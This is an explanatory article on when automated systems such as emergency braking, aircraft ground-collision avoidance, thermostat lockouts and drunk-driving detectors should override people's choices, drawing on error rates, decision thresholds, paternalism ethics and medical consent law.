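# When an automated system should override a person's choice: telling emergencies from inconveniences

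## What an automated override is and the two ways it goes wrong

An automated override is a machine action that replaces, blocks or goes beyond what a person has chosen. A car that brakes while its driver is still pressing the accelerator overrides the driver, but one that only sounds a chime does not, because the driver can ignore it. Engineers build overrides for emergencies, meaning situations that meet written conditions under which the machine may act. No sensor perfectly separates those situations from ordinary ones, so any system that can override people will sometimes do so needlessly and sometimes fail to do so when it should.

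The most familiar example is automatic emergency braking. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), it applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not braked, or adds force when the driver has braked too gently. In aircraft, automatic ground-collision avoidance takes over the controls and steers away from terrain when a crash is otherwise likely. An implanted defibrillator, a device in a heart patient's chest, delivers a shock when it detects a life-threatening rhythm. It acts without asking because the patient may be about to lose consciousness, but it does not go against a decision the patient has made. A company that runs a chatbot may also alert the police when a user's messages point to coming violence, a step that goes well beyond the user's choice to type to a chatbot.

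### Warning and overriding

Many systems warn a person before overriding them. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended a US standard that requires both a forward collision warning and automatic braking. The car alerts the driver, then brakes if the driver does not.

The two steps differ in who makes the final decision. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on cockpit alerts, uses "warning" for its most urgent category, which covers conditions that call for an immediate response from the crew. It is still up to the crew to respond, because even a voice that calls out "pull up" doesn't move the aircraft's controls.

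A warning system has a second layer of judgement, which is its user. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) treats the tool and its user as one system, in which the tool flags something and the user weighs the flag against their own reading of the situation. A good user can reject a bad alert. An override has no such check, so a detector's mistake leads directly to an action, such as braking a car or delivering an electric shock.

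That risk can be worth accepting because warnings only work if someone is able to respond. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a contractor's report for the FAA, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) point out that pilots still fly working aircraft into the ground with terrain warnings installed. The pilot may be fixated on another task, disoriented or unconscious. They write that automatic recovery significantly reduced such crashes on military fighters, where systems that relied on the pilot had not reduced them enough.

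### The four outcomes

Whatever the machine, each situation it meets ends in one of four ways.

| | Emergency | No emergency |
|---|---|---|
| **System acts** | Justified intervention (true positive) | Needless intervention (false positive) |
| **System holds back** | Missed emergency (false negative) | Person rightly left alone (true negative) |

To judge a system, one has to know how often each outcome occurs, and a small invented example shows how to count them. Suppose a system meets 10,000 situations and 10 of them are emergencies. The base rate, which is the share of all situations that are real emergencies, is then 0.1%. Suppose also that the system acts in 9 of the 10 emergencies, and in 100 of the 9,990 ordinary situations. Three further measures follow:

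- Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the system detects. Here it is 9 out of 10, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of ordinary situations that the system correctly leaves alone. Here it is 9,890 out of 9,990, or about 99%.
- Predictive value is the share of the system's interventions that meet a real emergency. Here it is 9 out of 109, or about 8%.

In this example, a detector that is right about 90% of emergencies and 99% of ordinary situations still intervenes needlessly eleven times for every time it intervenes correctly. This happens because the base rate of emergencies is so low that 1% of the ordinary situations outnumber all the emergencies. If 100 of the 10,000 situations were emergencies, the same detector would have a predictive value of about 48%.

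Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. This system is right in about 99% of situations, but a system that never acted would be right in 99.9% of them while missing every emergency.

### Why reducing one error raises the other

Most detectors reduce their evidence to a number, such as the estimated probability of an imminent crash. The designer picks a threshold, and the system acts whenever the number is above it. Emergencies tend to produce higher numbers than ordinary situations, but the ranges overlap. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night may produce a lower number than a harmless object beside the road.

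Lowering the threshold keeps every existing intervention and adds others. Some of the added interventions may be in emergencies that the system used to miss, and others will be in ordinary situations that it used to leave alone. Raising the threshold can only remove interventions, of both kinds. The table below shows the same invented detector at three thresholds, with a better detector in the last row.

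| Detector and threshold | Missed emergencies (of 10) | Needless interventions (of 9,990) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, low | 0 | 500 | 100% | 95.0% | 2.0% |
| Original, middle | 1 | 100 | 90% | 99.0% | 8.3% |
| Original, high | 4 | 10 | 60% | 99.9% | 37.5% |
| Better detector | 0 | 40 | 100% | 99.6% | 20.0% |

Moving between the first three rows reduces one kind of error but increases the other. No threshold gets the original detector to the last row, because the overlap between its readings is fixed. To reach that row, the designer has to shrink the overlap with a sharper sensor, a second sensor of another kind or better software for interpreting the readings. Watching the situation for longer can also help, but it uses up time in which the system could have prevented the harm.

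This problem is currently delaying American car regulation. Preliminary tests of 2025 models indicated that automatic braking still has trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In a November 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031, instead of September 2029, to meet its stricter standard, and asked for data on false-positive braking. A carmaker could probably detect more pedestrians in the dark by lowering the braking threshold, but its cars would then brake for more things that are not pedestrians. Avoiding that trade-off requires better detection, which takes longer to develop.

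### Nuisance activations and faults

Needless interventions have two causes, which need different remedies. The FAA distinguishes them for cockpit alerts. A nuisance alert is unnecessary in the particular condition, although the system is "functioning as designed". A false alert comes from a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. The statistical term "false positive" covers both. The same distinction applies to overrides. A nuisance activation is a needless intervention by a working system, and any other needless intervention is a fault.

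Paccar recalled more than 6,000 Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks in November 2026 because of a fault in their automatic emergency braking. According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, the radar software did not save its settings properly and fell back on a default that placed the radar further to the left than it really was, so the truck could brake for a slow vehicle in the next lane. Paccar estimated that only 0.1% of the recalled trucks had the fault, which dealers can fix with a software update. The article also mentions truck drivers who told regulators about braking set off by shadows. If the equipment on those trucks was working properly, restoring the correct settings would not solve their problem.

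It is often hard to tell from the outside which of the two has happened. In NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), which opened a deeper investigation of Honda Insight and Passport cars, owners alleged hard braking with no apparent obstruction ahead. Many said that dealers could not reproduce the problem or told them it was normal. Honda suggested that some customers did not properly understand the system's limits. Honda and its dealers may have been right, but then the complaints describe nuisance activations, which an owner can do little about. Even if the system is working as designed, with no broken part, its designer may have chosen a poor threshold for braking.

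LeClair and colleagues also distinguish activations by their consequences. For an aircraft, they call an activation a "nuisance" only if it merely interferes with the flight. They class it as unsafe if it could become dangerous unless the pilot steps in, even if it began as a minor failure. Their three requirements for a ground-collision system follow from this distinction: do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. The first two both concern needless interventions, some of which are much worse than others.

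### What each error costs

When a system misses an emergency, the result is the harm it was there to prevent, which in these fields is usually injury or death. In 2023, 12,429 people died on American roads in crashes involving a driver at or over the usual legal alcohol limit, according to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). The report, written for Congress, covers cars that would detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving.

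A miss can leave people worse off than if they had no system, because people adjust to the machines they use. Gadala and colleagues cite research in which experts overlooked targets they would have found unaided when their alerting tool missed them. Users can come to assume that no alert means no problem. Those findings concern alerts, but a driver who counts on the car to brake could plausibly make the same mistake.

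Needless intervention causes more varied harms. A sober person whose car will not start loses the freedom to use it, an error NHTSA names alongside the failure to stop an impaired driver. A person whose harmless messages bring the police to the door is also harmed, and may be in more danger than before.

The intervention itself can also create danger. NHTSA warns that if a car detects a drunk driver while it is moving, stopping it in its lane may have significant unintended consequences. Unexpected braking is similarly risky because the driver behind has no reason to anticipate it. When NHTSA stepped up an investigation of Honda CR-V and Accord cars in 2024, it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might relate to needless braking. These were allegations, and nobody had established the cause of each crash.

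Other cases look milder. In 2026 the agency closed its inquiry into nearly 695,000 Teslas after finding a low demonstrated safety risk, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026). The cars had generally stayed in their lanes and had not created a significant risk of rear-end collisions. Reports had also dropped after software updates, to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. So the harm from a needless intervention seems to depend heavily on how forceful it is and where it happens, which a count of false positives does not capture.

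The third cost is that people stop cooperating. The FAA cautions that crews who have seen too many false or nuisance alerts may ignore a real one. Gadala and colleagues give the example of a smoke alarm set to react to the faintest smoke. Its owners may learn to ignore it and end up at greater risk than with a less sensitive alarm. People can't ignore an override such as automatic braking in the same way, because it acts regardless, but they can turn it off if it has a switch. LeClair and colleagues report that operators of small aircraft often ignore or disable collision-avoidance systems that are prone to nuisances.

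Needless interventions can lead to missed emergencies if they make users switch the system off. In the invented example, the system detects all 10 emergencies at the low threshold and 9 at the middle one. Suppose that the 500 needless interventions at the low threshold lead a fifth of users to disable the system, while nobody disables it at the middle threshold. If those users meet emergencies as often as everyone else, the low threshold now prevents harm in at most 8 cases out of 10. It therefore protects fewer people on the road than the middle threshold, even though it looked safer on the test track.

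### The order of the decisions

A designer therefore has to decide more than a single number. Most of these decisions depend on earlier ones, so they have a natural order.

1. Write down what counts as an emergency. Until someone has done this, nobody can count either error.
2. Set the threshold, by comparing the cost of a missed emergency with the cost of a needless intervention.
3. Decide how much weight the person's own choice carries. A driver who is steering hard around an obstacle may have seen something that the sensors have not.
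4. Decide how long to wait. Delay brings better evidence and gives the person a chance to act, but the system has to move before the last safe moment, the latest time at which it can still expect to prevent the harm.
5. Choose how far to go, from a message up to full control, and who may cancel the intervention.
6. Plan for the system's own failures, including what it should do when it can no longer judge the situation.
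7. Test for both errors before release and keep measuring them afterwards. Poor results send the designer back to the threshold, or to the detector.

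## Writing down what counts as an emergency

People disagree about what "emergency" means, so a designer has to replace it with conditions that someone can check. A good definition lets an engineer decide beforehand what the system should do, and lets an investigator decide afterwards whether it should have acted. The conditions can cover how bad and how likely the harm is, how much time is left, whether anyone could undo the harm, whether the person can still act or answer a question, and who would be harmed.

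### The six conditions

The severity condition stops the system from overriding a person to prevent minor harm. A car about to hit a pedestrian meets the condition, but a car about to scrape a kerb does not, even if the scrape is just as certain and imminent. Without the condition, the car could brake hard to avoid the scrape.

Likelihood is necessary because almost any ordinary activity could end in disaster. A pilot who is seconds from a ridge and still descending passes. A pilot on a normal route through the mountains fails, because mountains kill some pilots but will probably not kill this one. A system that considered only severity would keep both of them on the ground. (How likely is likely enough is a question for the threshold.)

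The time left determines whether a gentler step would work. A car closing fast on a stopped lorry is an emergency, but worn brake pads are not, because the driver has weeks to visit a garage. If the definition ignored time, the system might prevent the car from starting because of worn pads when a warning light would have been enough.

The reversibility condition allows the system to override a choice only when the harm would be hard to undo. Erasing the only copy of a company's records meets this condition, but moving them to the recycle bin does not, because an office worker can restore them with a click. Without this condition, the system would block mistakes that people could easily correct themselves.

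The fifth condition concerns the person's own response to the hazard. A driver meets it if they have fainted, or if they have not seen the hazard and there is no time to warn them. A driver who has seen the hazard and is already braking hard enough does not meet it. Without this condition, the system would treat all three drivers alike and might interfere with the one who is coping. The condition also matters for people who stated their choice in advance, as medical law shows.

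Finally, the harm must threaten someone who has not accepted the risk. Drunk driving meets this condition because it also endangers other road users, but a solo climb by someone who has weighed the risks does not. Without this condition, the system would have to treat both cases the same way, either stopping the climber or letting the drunk driver go because he had made his choice.

### Mill's bridge

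In the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge that others have found to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill writes, they may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

This permission applies only when the danger is certain and there is no time to warn the man. When there is just a risk of harm, Mill thinks nobody but the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, so others should warn him and then leave him alone. He makes exceptions for a child, for someone who is delirious, and for someone too excited or absorbed to think properly. It seems to follow that the bystanders should let go once the man has understood the warning, because they can no longer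 assume he is making a mistake.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance fits Mill's example well. Pilots very rarely want to fly into the ground, and a pilot fixated on another task is absorbed in much the way Mill describes. The fit depends on Mill's exception for people in that state, because no detector is certain. Without it, his rule would allow any system that ever produced a false positive only to give warnings.

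Mill's man on the bridge endangers only himself, whereas a car can kill a pedestrian. Mill allows society much more power over actions that harm others. But he warns that the power to prevent crime is easier to abuse than the power to punish it, because people can describe almost any freedom as making some crime easier. So even when other people are at risk, a definition of an emergency still needs its conditions on how likely and how soon the harm must be.

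### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people, without their consent, for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* distinguishes soft from hard paternalism using the example of a man about to cross a dangerous bridge. He speaks only Japanese, and the bystanders cannot explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him back until someone can find out whether he knows the bridge is dangerous. If he does know and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist has to let him, but a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him.

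The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft position in *Harm to Self*. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg protects a choice only if it is "voluntary enough". Coercion, a factual mistake, strong emotion, bad reasoning or haste can make a choice less voluntary. Someone who sprinkles poison on their food, thinking it is salt, has not chosen to eat poison. The standard also rises with the size and permanence of the harm, so a hasty decision that could be fatal calls for a check that a hasty decision to skip lunch does not. This is a good reason to include severity and reversibility in the definition of an emergency.

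Arneson's main objection is that Feinberg's rule puts too much weight on voluntariness. The rule could allow others to stop a man who decides on impulse to race his car along a foggy road, even though he may be acting in character and may stand by the decision even if it ends badly. But it would protect an equally disastrous choice if he had thought it over calmly. The problem is worse for a machine, because a car can measure how fast its driver is approaching a bend but not how carefully he has thought about the risk.

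Arneson defends hard paternalism. He argues that interference comes in degrees, and that a seat-belt law restricts a person far less than a government that dictates how to live. When a slight intrusion would prevent an enormous loss, he considers an absolute refusal to intrude fanatical. The best objection is that someone else then decides what is good for the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who jumps from a window because he believes he will float to the ground. Restraining him corrects a factual mistake, but if he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, restraining him overrules his values.

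Sensors can establish facts, such as that a lorry has stopped, but not whether a risk is worth taking, so soft paternalism looks like the better default for automated overrides. The strongest cases for hard paternalism, such as seat belts, are better left to laws that legislators debate in public.

### The dignity of risk

*The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972), whose title uses the term of its time for people with intellectual disabilities, argues that too much protection can also do harm. Perske, who directed an Omaha association for children with such disabilities, wrote it after a study tour of Sweden and Denmark. In Stockholm, he found youth clubs whose members had to make their own way home from unfamiliar parts of the city. Elsewhere, he saw people with intellectual disabilities operating heavy punch presses and living in buildings with steep spiral staircases.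 He thought that shielding people from such normal risks damages their dignity and development and lowers them in the eyes of others. If he is right, reduced capacity does not by itself justify an override. For example, a person who needs help with money may be perfectly able to decide to walk home in the rain.

In several of Perske's examples, the staff choose the risk. Club leaders would plan a day out and then arrange to be "called away", leaving the members to cope. The idea of "dignity of risk" is more convincing when people choose the risk themselves, because there is less dignity in facing a danger that someone else has picked. An institution could also use the phrase to excuse neglect. Perske asks only for a "fair and prudent share" of risk, in keeping with each person's abilities, but he does not say who decides what is prudent. His evidence is also thin, since he describes what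 he saw and gives no accident figures.

### Medicine's exception to consent

Doctors already have a rule of this kind. They normally need a patient's consent, and in common law it is battery to treat someone without it. The Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990) sets out the exception for emergencies, which has three requirements:

- The patient is unable to decide, and nobody with authority to decide for them is available.
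- Waiting for consent would risk death or serious injury.
- A reasonable person would agree to the treatment, and this patient probably would too.

The case depended on the last of these. In 1979 an ambulance brought Georgette Malette, unconscious and bleeding heavily, to an Ontario hospital after a car crash that killed her husband. A nurse found a signed card in her purse on which she identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood transfusions "under any circumstances". When her condition worsened, Dr David Shulman gave her blood anyway. He doubted that the card reflected her current wishes, since she might have changed her beliefs, signed under pressure or not understood the risks.

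She recovered and sued. The trial judge found that Shulman had treated her competently and may well have saved her life, but still awarded her $20,000 for battery. The appeal court agreed. Doctors may act without consent on the assumption that the patient would want help, and Shulman could no longer assume that once he knew about the card. The court found no evidence to support his doubts.

An objection does not always count as a refusal. Guidance from VACEP, which represents emergency physicians in Virginia, allows treatment over a patient's objection if the patient lacks the capacity to decide, needs treatment immediately to prevent death or serious injury, and has no decision-maker reasonably available. Malette's card counted as a refusal because she signed it while she had the capacity to decide.

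Doctors also have duties once they have used the exception. In *Informed Consent* (2022), the American Medical Association expects them to inform the patient and seek consent for further treatment as soon as they can. Loma Linda University's *Emergency Treatment When Consent Is Unobtainable*, a hospital policy, restricts the physician to treating the emergency condition and requires a signed record of why the treatment was necessary. Similarly, a designer could have the machine hand back control promptly and log why it intervened.

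Many automated overrides go further than the medical exception, which lets a doctor treat an unconscious patient who has made no decision. A car that brakes while its driver accelerates overrides the choice of someone awake and competent, much as a guide dog does when it disobeys an unsafe command. The doctor and the car both act when there is no time to get an answer and little doubt about what it would be. The car may also be protecting a pedestrian, whereas Malette's refusal put only her own life at risk.

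### Harms that never become imminent

All of these rules work best when the danger is sudden. Many written tests require this, including OpenAI's "credible and imminent" standard for alerting someone to a threat. But some serious harms build up so slowly that they never become imminent. *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll, 2018) describes Fatima, who loves loud concerts. Her doctors have told her that without earplugs she may lose her hearing altogether within a year, and there is another concert tonight. One concert may make little difference, so no particular evening is an emergency, yet she could still end up deaf. Addiction often works this way, and so does the decline of an old man who eats a little less each month.

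One reply is that slow harms leave time for slower remedies, such as a conversation, treatment or help from relatives. According to LSU Law Center's *The Emergency Exception*, the main abuse of the medical exception is using it to treat chronically ill patients who cannot consent. Those patients should have a legal guardian, who can make decisions for them over months or years. This is a good answer for the old man, provided somebody notices him and starts the process. A machine could help by alerting a relative he has named, without taking control of his kitchen.

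It also helps to measure the time left until the last safe moment to act, rather than until the harm itself. Carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler can build up over hours, but the people in the house may become too confused to leave long before they die. A system that waited until death was imminent would act too late. An overdose is also an emergency, even if the addiction behind it took years to develop. Designers have to apply this idea carefully, because if every drink counts as the last chance to prevent an addiction, the condition no longer excludes anything.

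A hard paternalist would say that imminence isn't essential. Arneson thinks that even a tolerant society could reasonably ban methamphetamine, given the long-term misery it causes. Another argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Mill, is that stopping people from taking drugs that destroy the mind protects their autonomy by preserving their ability to make choices later. Both arguments support general laws more than a machine that intervenes in a particular case.

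None of these replies covers Fatima. She has heard the warning, she seems to understand it, and deafness would not take away her ability to choose. A soft paternalist rule would let her go to the concert without earplugs, and she may lose her hearing. This is a real drawback of requiring that harm be imminent. But a definition broad enough to include her would also include smokers, mountaineers and people who sleep too little, and a machine that is always on would have grounds to interfere with them every day.

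### Whose emergency: the Xcel lockout

Fatima's choice mainly affects her, but an electricity company in Colorado overrode thousands of people's choices to protect everyone else. On 30 August 2022, during a heat wave, a large coal-fired generator called Comanche 3 failed unexpectedly. CPR News (2022) reports that Xcel Energy then took control of the thermostats of 22,000 customers in its AC Rewards programme. Members let the company adjust their internet-connected thermostats in return for $100 on joining and $25 a year. Xcel had made 35 earlier adjustments over six years, and customers could always override them. This time they could not, and Xcel gave them no notice because, it said, it did not have time.

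The lockout lasted for hours. Tony Talarico found the thermostat at his partner's house fixed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Others reported indoor temperatures of up to 88°F (31°C). Talarico told the station that to him an emergency meant danger to "life, limb", or something like a massive wildfire.

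He and Xcel had different emergencies in mind. A house at 79°F is only uncomfortable for most people. But the Colorado General Assembly warns in a briefing that if demand for electricity exceeds supply, it can damage equipment and cause prolonged blackouts. A blackout during a heat wave could endanger people who rely on air conditioning or medical devices. Because the emergency was on the grid, the company could not defend the lockout as being for the good of the people it locked out. It had to show that the danger to others was serious enough to justify the burden. It also needed to consider whether the lockout might create a new emergency indoors, because 88°F could be dangerous for someone frail.

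Locking the thermostats also raises a question of fairness. Xcel had 1.3 million electric customers in Colorado, according to Boston 25 News, so it locked the thermostats of fewer than 2% of them. The danger to the grid does not explain why those particular households should bear the burden. Xcel's answer was that they had volunteered for it.

### What consent given in advance can justify

It is unclear whether the customers had volunteered for a lockout. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan utilities say their customers will control their own thermostats* quotes two statements from Xcel's website. The company promised in one that customers could opt out of control events "at any time", and warned in the other that "on rare occasions" a system emergency might lead to an event they could not override. Customers who read both had fair notice that a lockout was possible. However, CPR News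 found that the programme's public website advertised the programme as a way to manage demand on the hottest days and did not mention equipment failures.

Xcel Energy wrote a much better rule for the same programme in Minnesota. The terms it filed with regulators in 2019 allowed it to impose a mandatory event only after a Level 2 alert under the standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which means that a supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected energy needs. Customers can check afterwards whether there was an alert, and someone outside Xcel's thermostat programme decides whether to declare one. But Xcel could change the terms at any time, which is a serious weakness.

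Malette's card is a useful standard for judging advance consent, although it recorded a refusal. The court relied on the card because it was clear, covered a single procedure that ordinary people understand, and was plainly written for the situation she ended up in. By that standard, Xcel's customers had certainly agreed to warmer homes on hot afternoons. Their consent to a lockout that came without notice and was caused by a broken power plant was weaker.

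Asking customers for proper consent to emergency overrides would not have been hard. The AMA's guidance on emergency research allows doctors to enrol patients without consent only if nobody could have anticipated the emergency. Power plants break down often enough that a company could warn customers about it when they enrol. Yet in August 2026 GreaterGrid's sign-up page still promised AC Rewards customers "complete control", including the right to opt out of any event at any time.

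Even clear consent has limits. It covers only the person who gives it, so a customer who accepts a lockout has not accepted it for a partner, a lodger or a visiting grandparent. It also covers only the situations described, so an agreement about emergencies does not let a company lock customers out to save money on an ordinary afternoon. Mill argues that people cannot use their freedom to give up all future freedom, so he thinks the law is right not to enforce a contract to become a slave. Feinberg gives people more power to bind their future selves, but a permanent agreement with no way out is still hard to defend.

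Within those limits, advance consent can justify overrides that would otherwise be wrong. It is especially useful for slow harms. A gambler who knows that he loses control late at night can ask a betting site to lock his account until morning. If he demands access at 2 a.m. and the site refuses, it is following a decision he made with a clearer head. The lock is short and specific, and he set it up for that situation. Consent that people have given is also a much stronger justification than a guess about what they would agree to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the argument that we would all accept brief interventions to prevent suicide, since we know we are prone to depression. That may well be true, but a designer who relies on it is still guessing what other people would accept.

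### Sorting borderline cases

The table below applies the conditions to eight cases, combining severity with reversibility. When only the person is at risk, an override must meet every condition, and a valid refusal rules it out. When others are at risk, the person's ability to decide matters less, because nobody can accept a danger on a stranger's behalf. The results assume the system has read the situation correctly.

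| Case | Severe and permanent? | Likely? | Little time? | Unable to act or answer? | Who is at risk? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drunk driver tries to start the car | Yes | Low for one trip, but well above normal | Yes, once the car moves | Partly, as drink impairs judgement | Driver and others | Override: prevent the start |
| A boiler leaks carbon monoxide while a family sleeps | Yes | Yes | Yes, before they become too confused to leave | Yes | Everyone in the house | Override: shut off the boiler and sound an alarm |
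| An experienced hiker continues after an avalanche warning | Yes | Possible | No | No | Hiker | Warn only |
| A listener's headphones are slowly damaging her hearing | Yes | Yes, over years | No | No | Listener | Warn, and offer a volume limit that she can remove |
| A man with dementia opens the front door in nightclothes on a freezing night | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Man | Override: hold the door briefly and call his carer |
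| The same man goes for his usual walk on a mild afternoon | Possibly | No | No | No, for this decision | Man | Leave him alone |
| A heart patient who validly refused further shocks goes into a dangerous rhythm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unconscious, but has already answered | Patient | Do not shock |
| A power company wants to lock thermostats to avoid a blackout | Yes, for people who depend on power | Yes, if an official alert is in force | Yes | No, but one household cannot decide for the grid | Everyone on the grid | Override only households that clearly agreed, and exempt anyone whom heat would endanger |

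## Setting the probability at which the system acts

Even with a written definition of an emergency, a sensor can only estimate how likely it is that one is happening. If a car's breath sensor indicates a 40% chance that the driver is drunk, the designer must have decided in advance whether that is enough to stop the car. That decision depends on how much good it does to stop a drunk driver compared with the harm of stopping a sober one.

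### Deriving the threshold

Call the probability of an emergency p. The designer needs two other quantities. B is the net benefit of acting in a real emergency, which means how much better off people are than if the system had held back. C is the cost of a needless intervention, also compared with holding back. Four steps lead from these to a threshold:

1. With probability p there is an emergency and acting gains B, which adds pB to the average result.
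2. With probability 1 − p there is no emergency and acting loses C, which takes away (1 − p)C.
3. Acting beats holding back when the average gain is larger than the average loss, so when pB > (1 − p)C.
4. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C. The system should therefore act when p exceeds **p\* = C / (C + B)**.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C, so the designer can measure both in dollars or both in injuries. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%. If B is nine times C, it is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Of ten situations at that probability, one on average would be an emergency. Intervening in all ten would gain 9C in the emergency and lose 9C across the other nine, so the system would break even. If B is 999 times C, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A threshold that low might suit a cooker that cuts its own power when it detects a possible fire, because having to switch a hob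 back on is a tiny inconvenience compared with losing a house.

Many interventions by a system with a 10% threshold will happen at probabilities well above 10%, so its predictive value should also be above 10% if its probabilities are accurate.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this rule into medicine in 1975 to help doctors decide when to treat a patient with an uncertain diagnosis. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy person. This is the same formula with H in place of C. Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). If the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, the doctor withholds treatment. If it is above a higher threshold, the doctor treats at once, and if it is between the two,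 the doctor orders a test. A machine could likewise take a second reading at intermediate probabilities if it has time.

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed to pick radar echoes out of noise, expresses the same rule in terms of sensor readings. The likelihood ratio of a reading is how many times as common it is in emergencies as in ordinary situations. The system should act when this ratio exceeds (C / B) × (1 − base rate) / base rate. If B is nine times C and one situation in 1,000 is an emergency, the reading has to be more than 111 times as common in emergencies. If one in 100 is an emergency, it has to be more than 11 times as common. The same reading can therefore justify an override where emergencies are common but not where they are rare.

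### What base rates do to a lockout for drunk drivers

The HALT Drunk Driving Act, a 2021 American law, requires NHTSA to mandate a lockout for drunk or impaired drivers in every new car. Detection must be passive, so the driver does not have to blow into a tube. According to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*, the options include sensors that sample the air in the car, fingertip readers, and scanners that track the driver's eyes and head.

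The base rate of alcohol-impaired driving is roughly 0.056%, or one trip in 1,800. This figure combines two estimates cited in NHTSA's February 2026 report to Congress: 227 billion driving trips a year, from a 2022 survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The rate is only rough because the sources and years differ and an episode may not be exactly one trip.

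Now suppose that every car had a detector with 99.9% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity:

- It would stop about 127 million impaired trips and miss about 127,000.
- It would also stop 0.1% of the other 226.9 billion trips, which is about 227 million.
- Its predictive value would be 127 / (127 + 227), or about 36%.

Nearly two lockouts in three would therefore stop someone who was fit to drive. To reach a predictive value of 90%, the detector could make only one wrong lockout for every nine correct ones, or about 14 million a year. That is 0.006% of unimpaired trips, so its specificity would have to be about 99.994%. Someone who makes 1,000 sober trips a year would then face a wrong lockout about once in 16 years, compared with once a year at 99.9% specificity.

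NHTSA's own estimate is lower. It warns that 99.9% accuracy could still produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and impaired drivers let through, but it does not explain how it reached that figure. One possible reason for the lower estimate is that most sober drivers have drunk nothing, and a breath sensor is unlikely to confuse them with someone over the limit. The agency is especially concerned about errors near the legal limit, which would affect far fewer trips. The total stays below 100 million only if the detector allows about 99.96% of unimpaired trips to proceed, so the agency cannot be treating 99.9% as the specificity for all of them.

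A designer can raise a detector's predictive value without improving the sensor by using the detector on drivers who are more likely to be drunk. Many states already require drivers with drink-driving convictions to use ignition interlocks, which prevent a car from starting if they detect too much alcohol on the driver's breath. NHTSA considers interlocks proven to work for this group. If one in 100 of these drivers' trips would otherwise be impaired (an invented figure), a detector with 99.9% sensitivity and specificity would have a predictive value of 91%.

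Another way is to stop the car only when two sensors agree, and the law allows carmakers to combine methods. If the second sensor were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, wrong lockouts would fall from 227 million to about 227,000, while missed drunk drivers would only double, to about 254,000. In practice, the mistakes would probably overlap. For example, two sensors that sample the air might both react to a drunk passenger when the driver is sober.

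### The dispute over the lockout

The law is named after Rana Abbas Taylor's family. In January 2019, a driver with almost four times the legal blood-alcohol level killed her sister, brother-in-law, nephew and two nieces in Kentucky. She told the Associated Press, in a report published by The Independent, that when manufacturers ask for more time, families hear that "more people need to die before we're willing to fix this".

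Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which campaigned for the law, says in *HALT Drunk Driving Law* (2026) that drunk driving kills 32 people a day. It cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year. That benefit would grow slowly because the rule covers only new cars. Postponing the whole roll-out by a year would still eventually lose a full year of the benefit, because every later stage would also arrive a year late.

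Opponents worry that the system would stop sober drivers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, told regulators in 2024 that a false positive on one trip in 10,000 could stop thousands of unimpaired drivers every day. At 227 billion trips a year, that rate would produce about 62,000 false positives a day once every car had the system. Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky imagines a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and whose car then classifies her as impaired. In the Dallas Observer's *Plano US Rep Targets Anti-Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch' Tech*, Representative Keith Self of Texas describes a woman whose car will not start while she is fleeing an attacker.

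Both sides have overstated their claims. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has said that the law would let the government control people's cars, but the law's definition covers only technology that detects impairment and then prevents or limits driving. MADD (2026) said in a press release that the law affects only people who drive while drunk or high, which would be true only if the detectors never produced false positives.

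Massie's example applies to systems that assess how someone is driving, but a breath sensor would not detect a swerve. It also involves a moving car, and stopping one is riskier than keeping a parked car from starting. Self's example is harder to answer because it could happen with any type of sensor and at the worst possible moment.

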